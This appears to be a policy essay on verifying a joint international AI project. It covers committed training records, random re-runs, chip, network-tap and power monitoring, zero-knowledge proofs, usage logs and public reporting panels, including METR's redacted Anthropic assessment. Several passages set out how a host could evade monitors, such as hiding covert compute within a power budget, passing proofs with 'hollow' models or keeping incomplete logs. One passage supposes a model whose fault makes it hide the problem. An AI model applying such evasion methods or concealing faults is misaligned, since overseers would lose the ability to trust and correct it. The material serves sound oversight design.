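A sealed test shows how a finished model behaves, but not how the project trained it or what else the project's computers were used for. The records that would show this contain nearly all the algorithmic secrets. The project can let its partners check these records without handing them over if it makes a binding commitment to their contents as it works and the partners can later have randomly chosen parts of the work repeated.

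### Committing to records and re-running them

Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips for ten weeks, and the project divides it into 100,000 segments of about a minute each. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a way for rival states to check each other's AI computers. A version for this training run might work as follows:

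1. At the end of each segment, software takes fingerprints of the data and code that the project used, and of the model before and after. The overseers receive these cryptographic commitments, and the project keeps the files.
2. The project writes a manifest, a list of what it claims each fingerprint covers. The overseers see a version with only broad labels, such as "training" or "file download".
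3. The overseers later choose some segments at random.
4. The project copies the files for those segments into a small, isolated computer cluster inside its own buildings, which both sides guard. The cluster checks the files against the fingerprints.
5. The cluster repeats the calculation and compares the result with the model that the project recorded at the end of the segment.
6. The cluster releases only whether the segments matched.

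The project cannot predict which segments the overseers will choose, so it has to keep honest records of all of them. If it alters a file afterwards, the fingerprint will no longer match. It also cannot secretly swap the model between two segments, because each segment has to start from the model the previous one produced.

Cankaya distinguishes several ways a check can fail. If a file is missing or does not match its fingerprint, the project has failed the check outright. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, the record may be false, but a cosmic ray or a software bug could also be the cause. The members need to agree in advance how to investigate such cases. Otherwise a cheater could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or the partners could accuse an honest host after a real malfunction.

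Computers also round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Engineers can fix the order to prevent this. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent technical papers includes a demonstration that a finished model's calculations can be reproduced exactly. Engineers have many more sources of variation to control in a training run spread over thousands of chips.

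A match proves only that the declared data and code produced the model. If the host put examples that favour its own interests into the declared data, every segment would still match. Auditors would have to read the data to find those examples, but they would at least know it was the data the project had used.

### How many checks are enough

If a fraction *f* of the segments are false and the overseers check *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1% are false and the overseers check 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

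| False segments out of 100,000 | Chance that 300 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 300 |
| 100 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 3% | 26,000 |

Segment length does not appear in the formula, so shorter segments reduce the computation needed for checking. Re-running 300 one-minute segments takes 500,000 chip-hours, or about three weeks on a cluster of 1,000 chips. With ten-minute segments, it would take 30 weeks. But with shorter segments, the project has to store more snapshots of the model or be able to recreate them.

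Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating but are likely to miss ten minutes of tampering near the end of a run. Since a short round of extra training can change how a finished model behaves, the overseers should re-run every such round in full. This is practical when the rounds are small, because a cluster of the same size can repeat an hour of training on 1,000 chips in an hour.

Cankaya argues that checks can deter cheating even if each one is likely to miss it, because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to escape detection every time. If the overseers had a 20% chance of catching a continuing violation each month, they would have a 93% chance of catching it within a year. They could also recheck old records with better software, so the host would have to hide violations from tools developed later as well.

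A host that needed to tamper only once would face much less risk. Late detection might also be useless. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run after someone has copied the model provides no warning. The members should therefore finish checking each model before anyone uses it.

### What chips, cables and power meters can show

The overseers also need a reliable source for the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three technical layers, any one of which might eventually be enough to verify compliance.

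| Layer | What it measures | What could leak | Who must build it | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside AI chips | The code and data each chip runs | Anything in the chip's memory | Chipmakers | Showing that a finished chip matches its published design |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of a group of chips | Prompts, answers and perhaps weights | Makers of network equipment whom both sides have vetted | Showing that the traffic came only from declared work |
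| Analog sensors | Power use, heat or radio signals | The timing and size of training runs, and perhaps the model's design | Sensor makers, and builders of trusted clusters for re-running work | Working out how much computing a reading represents |

Features built into the chips, such as secure enclaves, could eventually allow verification with the smallest margin of error. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes today's versions as better suited to checking single chips than to verifying a frontier training run. Pour Demain's test used eight protected chips, far fewer than the thousands in such a run.

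The partners would also have to trust the factory that makes the chips. Cankaya describes an attack in which a manufacturer changes the chemical treatment of a few transistors without adding parts or altering the layout. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change.

Engineers could add network taps to existing machines. Similar equipment already records traffic at stock exchanges, including Deutsche Börse's in Frankfurt. In Cankaya's design, a tap at the edge of a group of chips sends the overseers only fingerprints of the traffic. The host receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recalculates the fingerprints, so it can detect any extra information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar design, in which processors that belong to mutually distrustful parties check each other's results.

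One tap could cover a few hundred chips in machines that run finished models. Training is harder to monitor because the chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Engineers would have to place the tap at the boundary of the whole cluster or sample the traffic on its fastest internal cables. They are still testing whether simple optical splitters work at those speeds.

Power meters are easier to install, but they are poor at revealing hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy an Nvidia A100 chip uses for each arithmetic operation and found that it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the number format and the data. The host could run its declared work in the most energy-efficient way and use the energy it saved for hidden work, and the meter's total would still be consistent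 with the declared work.

Their results can be written as two limits. Let *h* be the share of a chip's capacity that the declared work uses. Hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, can be no larger than the smaller of these:

- the energy limit, 2.14*h* + 0.26
- the time limit, 2(1 − *h*)

The energy limit rises with *h* because more declared work provides more cover, and the time limit falls because less of the chip is free. The 2 appears because hidden work could use a simpler number format that the chip processes twice as fast. The two limits are equal, at about 1.16, when *h* is 0.42. So in the worst case, overseers who knew the declared work and its number format could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's normal capacity.

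This worst case assumes that everything favours the cheater at once. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. The worst case falls to 5.9% if the overseers re-run the declared work, know the chip's clock speed and can assume that the hidden work resembles a real language model. Nobody yet has a deployable way to verify the clock speed, and without that check, re-running the work hardly improves the result.

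These figures come from single chips. If 5.9% also held for a site with 100,000 chips, the host could hide the work of 5,900 of them. Power meters alone would then not be enough for a treaty that required detecting any secret run on more than 1,000 chips.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might read the clock speed from the chip's radio signals. The SL5 draft requires shielding around the racks to contain those signals, since researchers have shown that a chip's magnetic emissions can reveal a model's design. The antenna would therefore have to sit inside the shielding, connected to a simple device that reports only the clock speed. Both sides would need to inspect that device.

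### Work that nobody declared

Overseers can check the work a project declares by choosing samples from it. They can't sample undeclared work this way, so to check for it they have to account for all the time on known machines and make sure that there are no other machines.

On known machines, verifiers can add up the work they have verified and check whether enough chip-hours remain for a violation. They can also test whether a machine has room for a hidden model. In the test Cankaya describes, they fill the machine's memory with random data, then request randomly chosen pieces of it within a very short deadline. A machine that had kept space for something else would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere and would respond too slowly. Filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the group's disks would take hours.

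Another approach is to make some machines unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow connections to everything else. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers but not the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. The members could use this design wherever the project only runs finished models. A single group might still be able to give a finished model some extra training, so each group would need other checks.

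Hidden machines are a bigger problem, and network taps cannot find them. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips. Small numbers of chips could still go untracked. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The paper identifies no way to find every cluster that small.

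The partners therefore cannot rule out secret research by the host. They have a better chance of keeping the project's own model off hidden machines, because the host would first have to get the weights out of the weight enclave. The limit on outgoing data, which the project needs anyway to guard against foreign spies, would also slow the host down, but only if the host could not remove the limit on its own.

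### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. American and Soviet treaties limited missiles and bombers rather than warheads, partly because inspecting a warhead could reveal its design. Researchers have therefore developed information barriers, which let an instrument take a sensitive measurement but show the inspectors only a simple result, such as yes or no.

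One method compares each warhead with a "golden copy", a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspectors chose it at random from deployed weapons. If the two match, the inspectors can accept the warhead being checked without knowing how either works.

Both sides then have to trust the same instrument. The host fears that it will secretly record the design, and the inspectors fear that it will accept a fake. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, explain why modern electronics make that trust difficult. A digital barrier may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to show, so nobody can confirm that it has no hidden functions.

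Researchers built a barrier without any digital chips. The instrument sends neutrons through an object, and the neutrons' arrival times reveal which isotopes absorbed some of them. A full record of those times could give away the object's design, so the circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within time windows the two sides have agreed on, and shows the count on a row of lights. The host also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so the inspectors can compare two objects but cannot work out the properties of either from the counts.

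The circuit has about 500 parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them. The trial used highly enriched uranium in place of a genuine warhead and depleted uranium in place of a fake. Measurements of the enriched uranium agreed with one another, and the depleted uranium gave a different result. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with parts during manufacture or delivery. They have not worked out a procedure for certifying the device or for checking the detector and cables around it.

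500 simple parts would not be enough for an AI project to re-run a training segment. In Cankaya's solution, the host, the overseers and a third party each supply their own computers, which receive the same files and repeat the same calculation, so the parties don't all have to trust one device. A result leaves only if all three sets of computers produce the same result, and the host sees a copy of everything that leaves. The parties share only simple equipment, such as glass fibre splitters and one-way links, which they can examine under a microscope.

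With this arrangement, one compromised computer could not approve a false record or insert a file into the result on its own. It could still deliberately withhold agreement, and each time it did so could signal one bit to someone outside, so the members would have to limit how many faults they tolerate. The whole cluster might fit into three racks, small enough to guard much more closely than a data centre.

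Most partners do not make their own advanced AI chips. Cankaya suggests that they use a simple, trusted chip of their own to supervise a fast one from abroad. The simple chip would pass on the inputs but withhold the host's claimed result, so the fast chip could not copy it. The check would fail if the fast chip and the project's own machines shared a hidden flaw, because both would then give the same wrong result. The partners should therefore buy fast chips from more than one manufacturer.

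### Proofs without a trusted machine

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a shared cluster. It is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, the project would take these steps:

1. It publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. It runs the model and records every intermediate number. Software turns the calculation into a very long list of equations, such as "this number is the product of those two".
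3. It commits to the recorded numbers so that it cannot change them later.
4. The overseer sends random numbers, which the project uses to combine all the equations into a much shorter check. If even one equation was false, the short check will almost certainly fail.
5. The project mixes further random numbers into its replies. The overseer can see that the check succeeds but learns nothing about the weights.

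A simpler problem shows why one random check can cover so much work. A verifier can compare two lists of a million numbers by treating each list as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculating both polynomials at one random point. If the lists differ, the polynomials agree at fewer than a million points. With about 2^128 possible points, the chance of picking one where they agree is less than 1 in 10^32.

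*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three kinds of proof. The first shows that a committed model produced an answer. The second shows that the project carried out every training step on the committed data, and can combine the steps into a single certificate for the run. The third proves only a chosen property, such as a model's claimed score on questions the auditor has picked. Because the computation it requires does not depend on how long the training took, the third kind may be the most practical for a very large model.

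The main obstacle to the rest is the amount of computing required. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) write that existing systems require a prohibitive amount of extra work from whoever runs a large model. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the original work, proving a random 0.1% of the work would double the project's computing bill. Cankaya would start with re-running and switch to proofs if the computing they require falls far enough.

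These proofs also do not solve the problem of undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues note that a "hollow" model can pass some of them with little computation. A host could then claim that its chips had been working on a large model when they had done much less, and use the spare time for undeclared work.

### When a check depends on human judgement

Some questions, such as whether a training example favours American interests, are matters of judgement and cannot be written as equations. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that no method can verify in zero knowledge every calculation that depends on an outside source, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. This holds even if the checker is allowed to work much longer than the original calculation took.

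Their proof resembles a drug search in which a company claims to know a molecule that passes every laboratory test but wants to keep it secret. A checker who never asks the laboratory about that molecule cannot tell an honest company from one that invented the results. But to ask about the molecule, the checker has to know which one it is, which reveals the secret. The same limit applies to debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

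Chiesa and colleagues also found a way round the problem. If the outside source cryptographically signs each answer, the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed answers supporting its claim. This works for every calculation of this kind, given a standard cryptographic assumption. However, the source still sees the secret, and everyone has to trust it to sign only honest answers.

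The negative result matters for hidden loyalties, but it does not affect proofs that the project carried out its training steps correctly, because those steps are ordinary arithmetic. Experts from several member states could read the training data on site and sign each file they considered acceptable. The project could then prove to all nine governments that experts of, for example, three nationalities had signed every file in the run, without showing the governments any of the files. The governments would rely on the experts' judgement, and a spy among the experts could still remember what they read.

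Accurate answers can also give away secrets gradually. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds that transcripts can reveal more hidden information as an exchange continues, even when they lead the judge to the right decision. Abandoned exchanges can reveal information too. The paper suggests limiting who reads the transcripts, how long they are and how precise the answers are, but warns that each limit could affect how well the oversight works.

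The members could measure such leaks before relying on a system. They might give analysts everything the system releases and ask them which of four training methods the project used. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so a 40% success rate would mean the system was leaking. The study Daley cites, which measured and reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, suggests that such work is possible. A joint project would have to test the whole system, with analysts who could also use satellite images, hiring data and anything else available to a foreign intelligence service.

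### Who used the model, and for what

The same methods could produce usage totals without revealing what anyone asked the model. A program would add up the log entries and send every member the same monthly table, showing how many requests each office made, for what purposes and with how much computing power. Every member should be able to inspect the program's code before it runs, because none of them could see the others' entries.

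The host could keep a log that was accurate but incomplete. Network taps would help expose this, because the project would have to match the fingerprint of every answer leaving the machines to a log entry. Unexplained traffic would suggest that someone was using the model without logging it. Cankaya leaves open how practical this is, since much of the traffic in a data centre has nothing to do with running models.

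Users could also label requests with a false purpose. To check for this, an AI reviewer in the isolated cluster could read 300 random requests from each member and report only how many did not fit their labels. If a member had mislabelled 1% of its requests, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one, though the reviewer might not recognise it.

Even totals can reveal secrets when the numbers are small. Suppose one table shows 412 requests from Japan's trade ministry, and another shows 405 from the ministry without its Brussels office. Anyone with both tables can work out that the Brussels office made seven requests, perhaps just before trade talks. The members should agree on one fixed table, combine small offices and refuse to produce any other totals.

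The program could also add a small random number to each count. An error of about ten makes little difference to a total of 40,000 but hides a handful of requests. The project should publish each figure only once, because someone who saw the same figure 100 times with a different random error each time could average the results and cut the typical error from ten to one.

Frequent reports would reveal more than monthly ones. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that commercial AI services answer honestly, lists what remains visible even with zero-knowledge proofs, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its answers, changes of model and service outages. The design deliberately leaves out a running count of all requests. In a joint project, live figures could show a spy that a foreign ministry had suddenly become busy. Daley also warns that patterns of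 outages can reveal how reliable a country's computers are.

If a monthly table made the overseers suspicious, they could ask to see the conversations of the office concerned. Two reviewers, one from the office's own member state and one from another, could read them on site and report only whether the use had broken the rules.

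## What the public can be told

Most citizens of the member states will never enter the data centre or read a training log, so they will know only what the project and its overseers publish. Keeping the weights secret harms them little, because a huge file of numbers would not help them judge the project, but keeping quiet about an accident or a model's ability to help make weapons harms them much more. The members should therefore sort the project's information by how much it would help a thief or rival and how much it would help a citizen judge the project.

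### Seven kinds of information

| Information | Help to a thief or rival | Help to a citizen | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model should behave | Very little | High | At once, in full |
| What the model can do | Some | High | Broad findings at once, dangerous details never |
| The safety argument | Some | High | Before each major step, with redactions |
| Incidents | High until the repair | High | A notice within days, a full account after the repair |
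| Computing totals | Moderate | Moderate | Late and rounded |
| Training methods | Very high | Low | Not while they are valuable |
| Defences | High | Low | A general list at once, floor plans and settings never |

Developers often write a document that sets out how a model should behave, including whom it should obey and when it should refuse. If the project publishes this document, a citizen who catches the model favouring American exporters can show that it broke a stated rule. A rival would learn what the members want from their model, but not how to train one. If the armed forces use a version with different instructions, the project could keep those instructions secret but should disclose that the version exists.

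Findings about what the model can do need more care. A warning that it can break into banking systems helps banks, but the specific flaws should stay secret until someone has fixed them. For biological weapons, the project could publish the conclusion but never the questions and answers.

The safety argument is most useful before the project takes the step it concerns, while people can still object. Where the evidence depends on a secret method, the project should mark what it has left out so that readers can see which conclusions depend on it. After an incident, anyone whose systems the model has attacked needs to know immediately. Everyone else could get a short notice within three days and a full account after the repair or within 90 days, whichever comes first.

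A rival can combine computing totals that look harmless on their own. Suppose the project announces that it used 200 million chip-hours in one quarter. A minister tells parliament that serving users took 120 million, and a safety report lists 20 million for testing. If the project trained one model that quarter, the training took about 60 million. A rival that would need 240 million to reach the same published test scores now knows that the project's methods are four times as efficient as its own and worth spending money to find. The share of computing that goes to safety research would reveal less to a rival than the totals and be more informative to citizens.

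### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants developers to publish much more than most security offices would allow. He set out his reasons in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He was writing about an American company working with the White House, but most of the argument also applies to a joint project.

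He sees a good chance that someone will train AGI before 2030, and thinks the developer could hide it. He guessed that the public typically heard of a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and attempts to shut them down.

Under such secrecy, only a few dozen people would work out whether the AI was safe. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They might have to decide whether to retrain a model at great cost so that people could monitor its reasoning, or whom the model should obey if the company and the government disagreed. They would consult few outside experts, because each one could leak information. An employee who took a complaint to the president might find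 that the president already knew the secret and considered the complaint treason.

Kokotajlo expects a small, hurried group to miss something. Developers can repair many faults once they notice them, but a model might have a fault that makes it hide the problem. If that model is more capable than people and has wide access to computer systems, one such fault could be catastrophic. The group's members would have enough power to be tempted by a coup even if the model did exactly what they wanted.

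Secrecy might still be worth these risks if it kept rival states ignorant, but Kokotajlo doubts it would. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He once thought openness would intensify the race between developers, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also argues that a developer can tell the public what its models can do, and why it considers them safe, without releasing the weights.

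His proposals are specific:

- Company heads promise publicly not to train AGI in secret.
- Once a company's models reach an agreed score, it publishes its best internal results on every important measure.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to all the models that the company uses internally.
- The company publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites comments.
- Employees may criticise the safety case in public without submitting their posts for approval.

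He estimates these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models and the safety case. He concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner. He is less sure of the measures than of the argument behind them.

The point about spies depends on the project's security. If foreign services can read its internal reports, secrecy mainly keeps the public ignorant. But a project that reaches SL5 may keep those services out, and they would then learn something new from each publication. AI companies are still well short of SL5, so a new project should probably assume at first that rival states know what its models can do.

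Giving 10,000 researchers access would be the hardest proposal to adopt. At the 1% annual risk assumed for inspectors, foreign services would recruit about 100 of them a year. If each researcher held 100 conversations a month with the model, the project would have to monitor a million conversations a month. Human reviewers could perhaps read one in a thousand. If a thief used 100 conversations to collect material for training a copy, there would be about a 10% chance that a reviewer read any of them, so AI monitors would have to catch what the reviewers missed. The project could begin with a few hundred researchers, working in offices on its secure network, and add more if the monitoring proved reliable.

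Even a short post by an employee could give away a method. Someone outside the project's management could check each post for secrets within a day, but should have no power to remove criticism.

### Kantrowitz and the strength of open societies

Kantrowitz (1989), in *The Weapon of Openness*, argued that openness also makes a country stronger. The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that adversaries would use the same information, but thought an open society would gain more from it in the long run.

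He argued that people can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone important, but powerful people defend what he called "cherished" errors, on which their money or prestige depends. In open science, critics can attack these errors at meetings and in journals. Critics in a secret project cannot easily call in outside experts, so the side with more political strength tends to win. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption from anyone who might stop them.

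Kantrowitz conceded that secrecy can work for a short time. People from open institutions keep their good habits for a while, and a war gives them a reason to behave well. This would explain how the Manhattan Project succeeded. A joint AI project might have to stay honest for much longer, since MacAskill's interim treaty could run until 2045.

The essay offers few examples, and some evidence counts against its argument. Private companies often develop products in secret without obvious harm. The US National Security Agency and the large defence contractors have worked in secret for decades, and it is hard to show that they have got worse. The agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important code-breaking technique, years before academics published it. Nuclear scientists who held back their early results may have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead. Nobody knows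 how well any of these organisations would have done without secrecy.

Kantrowitz's strongest claim is that secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. His claim that the damage keeps growing is weaker. If the damage stays constant, a government might reasonably accept it for as long as secrecy brings enough benefit. The members of a joint project could guard against both possibilities by making each secrecy rule expire on a fixed date unless someone outside the project's management agrees to renew it.

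### What rivals learn from publication

An announcement can speed up rivals even if it contains no technical detail. It shows them that something is possible and helps them persuade investors or governments to pay for it. A result may also reveal which methods work. Suppose a rival has 16 approaches, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each. Finding the right one by testing them one at a time would take 8.5 months on average. A remark that identifies it would save an average of 7.5 months.

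Kokotajlo's argument about spies applies mainly to states. Companies generally spy on each other less well than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they have more to learn from what competitors publish. In MacAskill's plan, the members' own companies would have given up frontier training, but companies elsewhere would still read every report. If only careful developers publish, reckless ones gain most.

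People in the industry often hear about a new capability long before the public does. Citizens and legislators may hear the same rumours but, without a credible source, dismiss them as hype. Publication would therefore help citizens and legislators more than it would help well-connected competitors.

Disclosure rules can also discourage a developer from looking for problems. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, acknowledged this when it called for more transparency in 2025. METR suggested that developers could share some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. A joint project's treaty should list the required tests, so that managers cannot avoid a bad result by not testing for it.

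The disagreement is largely about how much time rivals would gain, and whether a closer race would make developers spend less on safety. Neither side has good measurements. Letting rivals gain six weeks might be acceptable if it meant finding a dangerous fault, but letting them gain a year probably would not be. The members can reduce the time rivals gain by publishing broad findings instead of detailed scores, and by having one office compare each new release with everything already public.

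### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 readers could see unusually clearly how much redaction can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

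Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could name the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts, but could not publish the evidence itself.

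Readers can still examine part of the case. According to Bot Mutiny, the company's scores on an index that combines many tests rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave a ratio of 1.4. These figures support some acceleration, but its size is very uncertain.

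They also cannot show whether progress will soon meet an obstacle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the report to mean that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis. Readers therefore have to take METR's word on this point. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having a report at all. Partners in a joint project would not have to accept redactions to get a report if the treaty guaranteed their access.

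An earlier report from Anthropic suggests that companies may withhold more than competition requires. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. It also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. But METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The fuller wording seems unlikely to have given a competitor a method.

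The difference mattered because the company had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

Legislators have not been able to see more than the public. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a House of Commons committee asked on 27 November for the redacted parts of METR's report and the reason for each redaction. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. In a letter with the same title, the committee's chair,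 Byrne (2026), replied that day that a reason not to publish something does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. The treaty for a joint project should give a few cleared members of each legislature the right to read unredacted safety reports.

### What an overseer's word is worth

An overseer who has seen the redacted evidence can tell the public whether the redactions were fair. How much the public can learn from that statement depends on whether the overseer would have reported unfair redactions.

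Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that a set of redactions is fair, and the overseer approves fair redactions 95% of the time. If the overseer would approve unfair ones only 20% of the time, an approval raises the reader's confidence to 95%. If the overseer fears losing access and would approve unfair ones 70% of the time, an approval raises the reader's confidence only to 84%.

METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, as Bot Mutiny notes. Its record suggests that it criticises companies anyway. In May, METR (2026) published its view that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, it passed on Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa.

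The wording of such a statement also matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assured readers that, except where noted, four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For an evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had removed, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and confirmed that none of it affected the conclusions. The list is more useful to readers, but neither statement lets them check the missing evidence.

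An overseer's statement about redactions may also be true but not cover key evidence that the document never included. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR had no specific redactions to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the company had not published in full, and METR did not review whether those omissions were appropriate.

A company's power to veto reviews also limits what the public can learn, because readers see only the reviews it allows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely, although it removed nothing. To judge redactions properly, an overseer needs the redacted and unredacted versions of a report, as METR (2025) had for an earlier Anthropic report, and the right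 to publish an unfavourable verdict.

### A public reporting panel

The members of a joint project could give these rights to a permanent panel. Daley suggests a similar panel, either cleared or jointly trusted, for testing how well rival states could monitor each other's AI. It would protect its methods but release its conclusions and their range of uncertainty. He warns that this will not work if the parties distrust the panel.

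In MacAskill's project, the legislature of each of the nine founding states could appoint one panel member for a single six-year term, so that no government could reward a member with reappointment. The panel would read the inspectors' and auditors' full reports and could question the people who wrote them. It would not need access to the weights, and would see training methods only where a conclusion depended on them.

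Every three months, the panel would publish its conclusions, its confidence in them and any dissents. For example, it might conclude that the newest model would give little help to someone making a biological weapon. Seven members might be at least 90% sure of this, and two might be only 60% sure because those two wanted the testers to train the model for longer first. Citizens would learn that the experts disagree and why, without any training method being revealed. The Huawei oversight board showed that such a body can publish severe criticism without helping attackers.

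The panel should also list what the project refused to show it. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. Readers at least know that it did not take place. METR also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what the company wanted to protect. In such cases, the panel could name only a broad category, such as "usage logs", and report whether the missing material affected its conclusions.

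The project's security office could propose redactions within two weeks, about as long as Anthropic had with METR's report. A redaction would stand only if five of the nine panel members agreed, and nobody could redact the conclusions, confidence levels, dissents or refusals. The host would probably object that the panel might release something dangerous by mistake. The treaty could let the host delay a disputed passage for 30 days while the panel heard its reasons in private, but not block the passage permanently.

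Every redaction should lapse after two years unless five panel members vote to renew it. If methods keep improving as fast as they did from 2012 to 2023, a two-year-old method will need about eight times as much computing as a current one to get the same result, so most old methods would be worth little to a leading rival. Instructions for making weapons and plans of the building go out of date more slowly, and the panel would probably keep renewing those redactions.

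The panel would itself be a target for spies. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates* page. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a state's intelligence service would try harder. The panel should therefore work inside the project's protected buildings and keep no sensitive papers elsewhere.

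Someone also has to check the panel, since its members could grow too close to the project or too fond of secrecy. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work. In a joint project, a similar body could review a random sample of the panel's redactions each year and publish how many it would have rejected. If that number was high, or if the same panel members kept dissenting for the same reason, the legislatures would know which full reports to request.
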